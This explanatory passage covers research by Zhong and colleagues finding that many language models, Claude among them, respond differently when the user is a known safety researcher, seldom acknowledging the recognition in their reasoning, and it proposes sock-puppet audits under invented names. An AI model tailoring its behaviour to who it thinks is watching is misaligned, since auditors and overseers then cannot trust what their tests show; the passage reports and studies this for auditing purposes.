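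Results for two people can't show that models treat safety researchers better than their critics. Zhong and colleagues also chose models and tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot, so the typical effect is probably smaller. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, showed no significant differences in suspicion between individuals. But the broader pattern wasn't limited to Claude, since 22 of 24 models from six families reported lower confidence with Askell than with ordinary users. Claude mentioned recognising the user in its written reasoning in only 0.84 percent of the transcripts checked in the main study.

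Unlike fairwashing, this effect can occur without a dishonest developer, and even when the model doesn't suspect a test. Concern about fairwashing seems to have developed from companies' motives, and concern about this effect separately, from unexpected effects of training. The method also looks like an independent reinvention. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested employers in Boston and Chicago by sending identical requests under different names, but Zhong and colleagues place their work among studies of models that recognise tests and chatbots that adapt to their users.

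A model may respond differently to different names, so auditors who test it under their own names may get results that don't apply to ordinary users, and two careful auditors may disagree. The sock puppet audit, which Sandvig and colleagues described in 2014, addresses this by repeating the test under many invented identities. On a social network this usually means opening fake accounts, but a researcher with direct access to a language model can change the name in the prompt.
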